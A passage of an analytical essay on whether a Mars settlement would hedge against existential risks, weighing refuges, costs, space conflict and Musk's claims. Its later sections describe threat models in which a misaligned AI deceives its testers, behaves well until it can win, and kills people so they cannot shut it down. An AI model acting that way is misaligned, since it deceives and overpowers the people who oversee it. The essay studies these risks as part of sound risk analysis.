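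Some refuges already exist. Beckstead mentions Switzerland, which reportedly has bunker places for its whole population, and submarine crews, who can stay underwater for more than 90 days. China and Western Australia also worked as refuges during the first two years of COVID-19, according to a study by the geographers Seth Baum and Vanessa Adams, which the Society for Risk Analysis described in *How Will Humans Survive a Global Catastrophe?* (2022). They worked even though neither is a sealed bunker and China isn't geographically isolated. But both later let the virus in, which would have been fatal if the virus had been worse.

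Baum had set a much higher standard in *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes* (2015), written with David Denkenberger and Jacob Haqq-Misra. According to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary of the paper, the best refuge is completely cut off from Earth's surface, whether underground, underwater or in space. It would have to store or make all its own food, and an underground one would also have to get rid of its waste heat. Refuges in space would be exceptionally isolated but very expensive, unless they could share missions that were being funded anyway.

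If investors pay for a Mars city because they expect profits, the insurance costs only the extra money needed to make the city self-sustaining. This is probably the best reply to the complaint that Mars costs too much, but investors looking for a profit have no reason to pay that extra cost.

Alexey Turchin and Brian Green, in *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe* (2017), propose using nuclear submarines as refuges, since they already make their own oxygen and fresh water. They estimate that a retired submarine could house 100 to 300 people for six months, for up to about $1 billion. Ten purpose-built ones would hold 2,000 to 5,000 people for two years or more and cost around $100 billion. Such a fleet would suit an asteroid winter better than a pathogen that persisted for decades. For long contamination, they would add island ports where the crews could start to rebuild. *Islands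 as refuges for surviving global catastrophes* treats islands as refuges in their own right. Turchin and Green regard all these refuges as a "Plan B" and would rather prevent the disasters.

Beckstead is more sceptical of refuges in general, and his reasoning also applies to Mars. A refuge matters only if the people inside survive and can then help civilization recover when nobody outside could. He thinks it very doubtful that they would be the only survivors of a period of intense destruction, and he expects biosecurity, nuclear security and emergency food planning to do more good.

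He sees some value in keeping skilled people, food and tools together in one place, because scattered survivors might struggle to organise. A city of a million would have a big advantage over a bunker in this respect. The economist Robin Hanson suggested stocking refuges with hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, since a hundred people can't run an industrial society, but a Mars city would have to run one to survive. Ord is fairly hopeful that survivors on Earth would recover without such help, because civilization arose independently at least five times after the last ice age. But those were farming civilizations, and Beckstead cites the historian Joel Mokyr's view that advanced technology might never have appeared anywhere if it had not developed in Europe. If Mokyr is right, a working industrial society on Mars would be worth a lot after a collapse on Earth.

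Nick D and Rob S agreed that sealed "lifeboats" were the best hedge against the worst disasters, but disagreed about whether to put them on Earth or in space. They estimated that a building on Earth for 4,000 families, or 16,000 people, would cost about $250,000 per family, $1 billion in total. For Mars, they took Musk's estimate of $100 billion to $10 trillion for a city of a million and scaled it down to 16,000 people, which gave $1.6 billion to $160 billion for transport alone.

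Both cost estimates look too low. The estimate for Earth is based on the cost of an ordinary office building, and the chief engineer of Biosphere 2 warned that a habitat which also had to supply its own energy would be "orders of magnitude more challenging". The estimate for Mars is based on the assumption that 16,000 people could do the work of a million.

By the end, the advocate of space had accepted that people should build lifeboats on Earth first, because they would be cheaper and the residents could get out if something went wrong. The advocate of Earth then conceded the whole debate, solely because a government could easily close a shelter on Earth when money or interest ran out, whereas bringing thousands of settlers home from Mars would cost billions.

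The first concession is more convincing than the second. Governments do lose interest in shelters, but they can also lose interest in resupplying Mars, and settlers don't become able to survive just because bringing them home is too expensive. The funding worry is a good reason to build several shelters in different countries, which the essay also recommends.

### A backup of knowledge on the Moon

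A data archive would be a cheaper but less complete hedge. While Musk's version uses engraved stone, Ezell, Lazarian and Loeb (2022), in *A Lunar Backup Record of Humanity*, propose a digital store maintained by people at a Moon base and updated from Earth by laser. It would start with books, journal articles, films, satellite images and the genetic information of known species. They estimate the total at roughly 11 million gigabytes, more than four-fifths of it genetic. In a 2013 test, NASA sent data by laser to a spacecraft orbiting the Moon at about 20 megabits per second, fast enough to keep up with the world's new books and papers. The archive would also record the events leading up to a disaster, like an aircraft's black box.

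The settlers could read the archive on site, but Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that recovery would still depend on how self-sufficient the settlement was. Survivors on Earth could use records kept there, such as the ceramic tablets that the Memory of Mankind project is storing in a salt mine.

### Dangers that settlement would add

The sum so far does not include a, the risk that the project itself creates. In *A City on Mars*, the Weinersmiths worry that nuclear powers could fight on Earth over the few good sites in space, and that people living in space could drop heavy objects on everyone else. Asteroid mining raises the same problem. Zach Weinersmith asked on the podcast what the rules would be for "flinging a million tonnes of iron and nickel" towards Earth.

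Anyone who can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it. Thorstad says that Ord and other leading writers on existential risk oppose research into deflection because they think mining and military uses are more likely to send an asteroid towards Earth than away from it. The natural risk is so small that even unlikely misuse could outweigh it. This also counts against Ian Stoner's suggestion of spending the Mars money on deflecting asteroids, though not against looking for them.

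The political scientist Daniel Deudney makes a broader case against space expansion in *Dark Skies* (2020). He fears that the inhabited solar system would resemble "the Polynesian diaspora—with hydrogen bombs", and that giant lasers might one day strike targets across the inner solar system about as fast as missiles now cross the Earth. *Space settlement and the time of perils*, a reply to Thorstad on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes both warnings and answers that distance gives defenders time to prepare, and that societies with little contact have little to fight about. The second answer suits isolated settlements better than Musk's Mars, which would rely on trade with Earth for decades. Weapons far weaker than a hydrogen bomb could also kill people who depend on airtight buildings.

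Looking much further ahead, Émile P. Torres, then writing as Phil Torres, argued in 2018 that humanity would split into a vast number of civilizations, too far apart for any government to keep the peace, and that each would have reason to fear the others. The astronomer Milan Ćirković replied in 2019 that colonizing space is the only viable route to long-term survival. In *The nutshell kings* (2022), he dismissed Torres's galaxy-destroying weapons as "bad science-fiction nonsense" and pointed out that people can already wreck the one planet they have. He is probably right about the weapons, but he allows that smaller ones could be used in a war between planets, and those would be enough for Torres's argument. Their debate has little bearing on a single city on Mars this century.

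If Ord's numbers are roughly right, rivalry in space would have to make an existential nuclear war about eight times as likely to cancel the 0.7 percentage points of risk that Mars removes, leaving AI aside. But if shelters on Earth could deal with pandemics, the other rows add up to only about 0.05 points, and making such a war 50% more likely would cancel them.

### Whether the danger would ever pass

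Many advocates see Mars as the first of many settlements, after which humanity would be much safer. The astronomer Carl Sagan called the dangerous period before then the "time of perils". Thorstad argues that people who think existential risk is very high can claim that reducing it is enormously valuable only if they also believe such a period will end soon. If the risk stayed at 20% per century, humanity could expect only (1 − 0.2) ÷ 0.2 = 4 more centuries. Even cutting the risk from 20% to 18% in every future century would be worth only five-ninths as much as the present century.

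Thorstad doubts that settling space would end the danger soon. It would protect people from natural disasters, but Ord puts the risk from those at 1 in 10,000, out of a total risk of 1 in 6. Ćirković notes that a civilization spread over many light years would have years to prepare for a catastrophe in another star system, but Thorstad replies that such a spread is many millennia away. The forum reply is more hopeful because, with enough settlements, only a few would have to survive, and some would cut off contact on purpose. That is reasonable for a solar system with dozens of settlements, but the first city on Mars couldn't safely cut itself off.

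Mars would still have some value as insurance, but that value is limited if the risk stays high. In Thorstad's simplest model, cutting this century's risk by some fraction is worth the same fraction of a century of human life. Lowering Ord's 1 in 6 estimate by 0.7 percentage points cuts the risk by about 4%, so the settlement would be worth about four more years of civilization, plus any protection it gives in later centuries.

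## Whether Mars would protect anyone from misaligned AI

A misaligned AI is a capable system that pursues goals its makers did not intend, which may conflict with human survival. It has the highest estimate on Ord's list, and Mars is a more doubtful hedge against it than against any other danger. Musk seems to have first heard about the problem from Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and still runs it as part of Google.

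Musk and Hassabis met at a conference in 2012, and Hassabis then visited SpaceX's rocket factory. In the New York Times account, which Gizmodo quotes, Musk said that colonizing Mars was a way to escape overpopulation and other dangers on Earth. Hassabis, who wanted Musk to invest in DeepMind, replied that this would work "so long as super-intelligent machines didn't follow". Musk was reportedly speechless. Hassabis gave his own version to Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson, who tells it in *The Control Key* (2023). In that version, they talk in the factory canteen, Musk lists the dangers as world war, an asteroid strike and the collapse of civilization, and Hassabis tells him to add AI.

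Soon afterwards Musk invested in DeepMind. That was a sensible response to the objection. If Mars can't limit the loss from an AI catastrophe, the remaining option is to make the catastrophe less likely, and an investor might have some say in how a company builds its AI.

The investor Peter Thiel told the columnist Ross Douthat in June 2025 that Musk took until 2024 to absorb the point, and then stopped believing in Mars. Thiel's account is weak evidence of what Musk thinks, because in the passage that Gizmodo reproduces, Musk says only that there is "nowhere to go", and Thiel infers the meaning about two hours after their dinner. Thiel was also talking about Mars as a political project, a place beyond the reach of "the socialist U.S. government" and "woke A.I.", rather than as a way to survive extinction. UnHerd (2025) paired the story with an interview from the month before, in which Musk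 told Fox News that colonizing Mars was essential to civilization's long-term survival.

### How an AI could reach Mars

Unlike an asteroid, a misaligned AI might pursue survivors on Mars, because its reasons for killing people on Earth could apply equally to them. If it killed people so that they could not switch it off or build a rival, a Martian city with computers and rockets would be the only group left that could do either. If people on Earth died as a side effect, perhaps because the AI took their land and energy, it would have less reason to hurry, though Mars also has land and minerals it could use.

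The long voyage to Mars would keep out a biological virus but do little to keep out software. A radio signal takes between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on where the planets are. Sending an AI model would take longer. At 20 megabits per second, the speed at which NASA sent data to lunar orbit by laser in 2013, a one-terabyte model would take just under five days to send. People in a Martian city that traded with Earth would want a much faster link.

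The AI might not need to send anything to Mars. In a February 2026 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out to Musk that Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, would already be on the ship. If people on both planets used the same model, they would be exposed to the same flaws. Settlers might get no warning from watching Earth, since a system that behaved well until it could win might turn against people on both planets at about the same time.

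An AI that had taken over Earth's industry could also build rockets and send machines to Mars, since they don't need food, air or a way home. Waiting for the planets to line up would delay an attack by up to 26 months. A Mars settlement would be fragile because its people would rely on computers and robots for power, most of their work and even air, which people on Earth can breathe without machines. Engineers could give the habitat manual valves and pumps, but a city of a million probably couldn't run on them for long.

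For AI, then, c (the chance that the catastrophe also reaches Mars) is roughly the chance that the AI goes after the settlement multiplied by the chance that it succeeds. If those chances are 80% and 90%, c is 72%. Replacing the 50% in the earlier table with 72% cuts the benefit against AI from 1.25 percentage points to 0.7. Nobody has good evidence for either input, but getting c much below 50% requires a fairly optimistic view of both.

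### One company building both

SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026 (Oreskovic, 2026), so the company that wants to settle Mars as a hedge against extinction now also builds frontier AI. The title of a report by Condon and O'Brien (2026), *‘Space-based AI is obviously the only way to scale’*, summarises the business case. Musk expects data centres on Earth to run short of electricity, and sunlight is plentiful in space.

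Musk's longer-term plan makes the safety problem harder. He told Patel that factories on the Moon could turn lunar soil into solar cells and radiators, with chips coming from Earth at first. A mass driver, a kind of electric catapult, would then launch AI satellites into deep space. If this worked, AI systems would have power, factories and a launcher away from Earth, quite possibly before Mars could support itself. A misaligned AI would not need to find its own way off Earth, because people would already have put it in space.

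Musk's defence is that he can't stop the industry and would rather influence it from inside. If other companies would build equally dangerous systems anyway, SpaceX's AI work adds little to a, the risk that the project itself creates. But Musk's own history is discouraging. In The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026), he says that he created OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, that its rival Anthropic then came out of OpenAI, and that this unintentionally accelerated AI. If the risk from AI is 1 in 10, as Ord estimates, a company that raised it to 10.7% would cancel everything a Mars settlement gains against the other dangers in the table.

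### What Musk has claimed

In July 2026, *Musk on Mars*, a post by the Tesla accessories seller Basenor, presented Musk as arguing that distance would help protect Mars from a rogue AI. It drew on two posts he made on X on 25 July, but its quotations from them don't mention AI. In one, Musk says that Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels and the fall of Rome convinced him to guard against "a potentially infinite dark age". In the other, he tells a critic he has always known that "dangers from Earth will also pose dangers to Mars". He apparently added that the difficulty of the journey reduces the risk, which is reasonable for armies and infections. Basenor added the reference to a rogue AI and the claim that it could travel no faster than a Starship.

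On 6 August, less than two weeks after those posts, Musk recorded an interview with Isaacson that aired in October. According to the Chinese news site ifeng, he said it was hard to imagine people controlling AI once there was a million times more digital intelligence than biological. He expects AI to control itself, as Anadolu Ajansı reported in *ABD'li milyarder Musk, gelecekte yapay zekanın kendi kendini kontrol edeceğini söyledi*. He also suggested that it might have no interest in ruling people, just as people don't usually interfere with chimpanzees in the forest. That comparison is less comforting than he intends, since chimpanzees are endangered largely because people hunt them and clear their forests, mostly without ill will.

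Musk hopes the AI's values will keep people safe. He wants it to be curious and to seek the truth, because he thinks such an AI would find people more interesting than rocks. Patel objected that physicists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union discovered truths about nature, but this didn't make them safe to trust with power. He also worried that an AI trained to pass tests could learn to deceive the testers. Musk replied that physics can't be fooled, and Patel answered that the people checking the results can be. Patel's argument is stronger, since an engine can work perfectly while its designer lies about what else it does. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called Musk's ideas about alignment "confused at best" in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* (2026).

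Even if Musk is right about curiosity, the protection wouldn't come from Mars. An AI that found people interesting would presumably spare them on Earth too, and one that didn't would have no reason to spare them on Mars. Musk told Isaacson that a curious AI may prefer to see humanity spread to several planets, but a settlement that exists because the AI is friendly doesn't insure against an unfriendly one.

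Musk gave Patel a different answer, saying "I'm not sure AI is the main risk I'm worried about." He said the important thing is that consciousness and intelligence continue, and he expects nearly all future intelligence to be AI. Patel asked whether SpaceX's mission was therefore to ensure that AIs on Mars would carry on even if something happened to the humans. Musk said yes, but added that he is "very pro-human" and wants people to be "along for the ride". This goal is coherent, but it changes what a Mars settlement is meant to insure, since an AI that killed everyone and then settled the galaxy might satisfy most of it.

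### When distance might help

A Mars colony would offer the most protection against an AI that can kill everyone on Earth but never leaves the planet. Such an AI might release a pathogen, for example, and then stop working because nobody was left to run the power stations and chip factories. The colony would survive that, but so would people in a good bunker on Earth, and the AI would no longer be a threat when they came out.

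Mars would be safer than a bunker only if the AI kept running and stayed on Earth. It could then find people underground much more easily than it could reach another planet. The AI might stay if its goals concerned only Earth and it didn't see the settlers as a threat. But it would have to be capable of holding a planet indefinitely and still never send a spacecraft to Mars, which people did with 1960s computers. The case for Mars over a bunker therefore depends almost entirely on the AI's goals, which the settlers couldn't control.

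People might also use AI as a weapon, to design a pathogen or fight a war. Distance would then help about as much as it does against any human attacker, unless the AI gave the attacker an easy way to strike Mars. But Ord separately estimates the risks from engineered pandemics and nuclear war, so an advocate who also counted these cases under misaligned AI would be counting some of the same risk twice.

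Finally, the settlers could keep their computing separate. They would have to refuse software updates from Earth, inspect every robot that arrived, and trust imported chips for the decades before they could make their own. They would also give up the most capable AI, and with it some of the labour that could make a small settlement workable, and they would still have no protection from a missile. A cheaper precaution would be to run air and water on simple, older computers disconnected from everything else, and keep plenty of spares. That seems worth doing whatever one thinks about AI, since it would also protect the settlers from an ordinary faulty update.

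### Which comes first

Even a settlement that could resist a misaligned AI would help only if it existed when the AI arrived. Musk now says a self-sustaining city on Mars is at least 20 years away, which means 2046 at the earliest. His earlier dates for Mars have slipped. In 2016 he suggested a landing by 2018 and later moved it to 2022, according to Scientific American's *Elon Musk says SpaceX will prioritize a city on the moon* (2026). SpaceX then aimed to send five uncrewed ships in 2026, but Basenor says that launch window will pass without a mission.

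Musk told The Economist in July 2026 that AI may exceed the sum of human intelligence in roughly five years, and that people are unlikely to be in control in ten. By his estimates, people will probably lose control of AI about a decade before a Mars colony could survive without Earth.

Musk's predicted dates for AI could be too early, as his dates for Mars have been, so later ones, such as 2040 and 2050, are also worth considering.

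These dates change f, the share of the risk that falls before the settlement is ready. In the worked sum, f was 50% for every danger, but AI risk probably isn't spread evenly over a century. The table instead spreads it evenly over the 20 years after AI becomes powerful enough to be dangerous. It compares a city that is self-sustaining in 2046 with one that becomes so 40 years from now, the low end of Musk's 2017 range.

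| When the dangerous period starts | f if the city is ready in 2046 | f if the city is ready in 2066 |
|---|---|---|
| 2031 (Musk's guess for AI exceeding all human intelligence) | 75% | 100% |
| 2040 (assumed) | 30% | 100% |
| 2050 (assumed) | 0% | 80% |

A Mars settlement would be ready in time only if Musk's timeline for Mars is right and AI advances more slowly than he expects. The 2031 row could understate the settlement's usefulness even if AI advances as fast as Musk expects, because an AI that outperforms people at most work may still be far from able to kill everyone. The settlement would also be more useful if the danger lasted much longer than 20 years.

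If the dangerous period starts in 2050, the city is ready in 2066, and the AI reaches Mars half the time, the settlement removes 0.5 percentage points of risk from AI, compared with 1.25 in the earlier table. Musk suggested to The Economist that the leading AI companies give their competitors a week or two to test each new frontier model before its release. The companies could start doing this now, and it would reduce risk as much as the settlement if it lowered Ord's AI risk by only one-twentieth.

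### If AI builds the settlement

The obvious reply is that advanced AI would also speed up the settlement of Mars. Hassabis, who raised the original objection, now predicts that AI will help people "colonize the galaxy" starting as early as 2030 (Burleigh, 2025, *Top Google exec says AI will rival humans in just 5 years*). AI could run the robots and also design factories that would otherwise take settlers decades to develop.

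But most of the speed-up would start only once powerful AI existed, which is also when the danger starts. If AI cut the remaining work to ten years, the settlement would still come too late for half of a risk spread evenly over 20 years. Some of the work would take longer than ten years even with AI. Finding out whether children born on Mars become healthy adults takes about 20 years, and a settlement that waited for the answer would come too late for the entire risk.

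If the AI that designed the settlement's life support and ran its robots was misaligned, the settlers would depend on its work to survive, and c would be close to 100%. They would be safe only if people had solved the alignment problem on Earth first, at least for the systems the settlers took with them.

A civilization that had such AI under control might still want a second planet. Someone else could build a misaligned system later, governments could still fight, and unforeseen dangers would remain. With robots doing the work, the settlement would also cost far less. But the same AI could develop vaccines, spot outbreaks early and build sealed shelters on Earth, which would leave less for Mars to insure against. Settling Mars might well be worth the lower price by then, though probably more for people's other reasons for going than for the extra safety.
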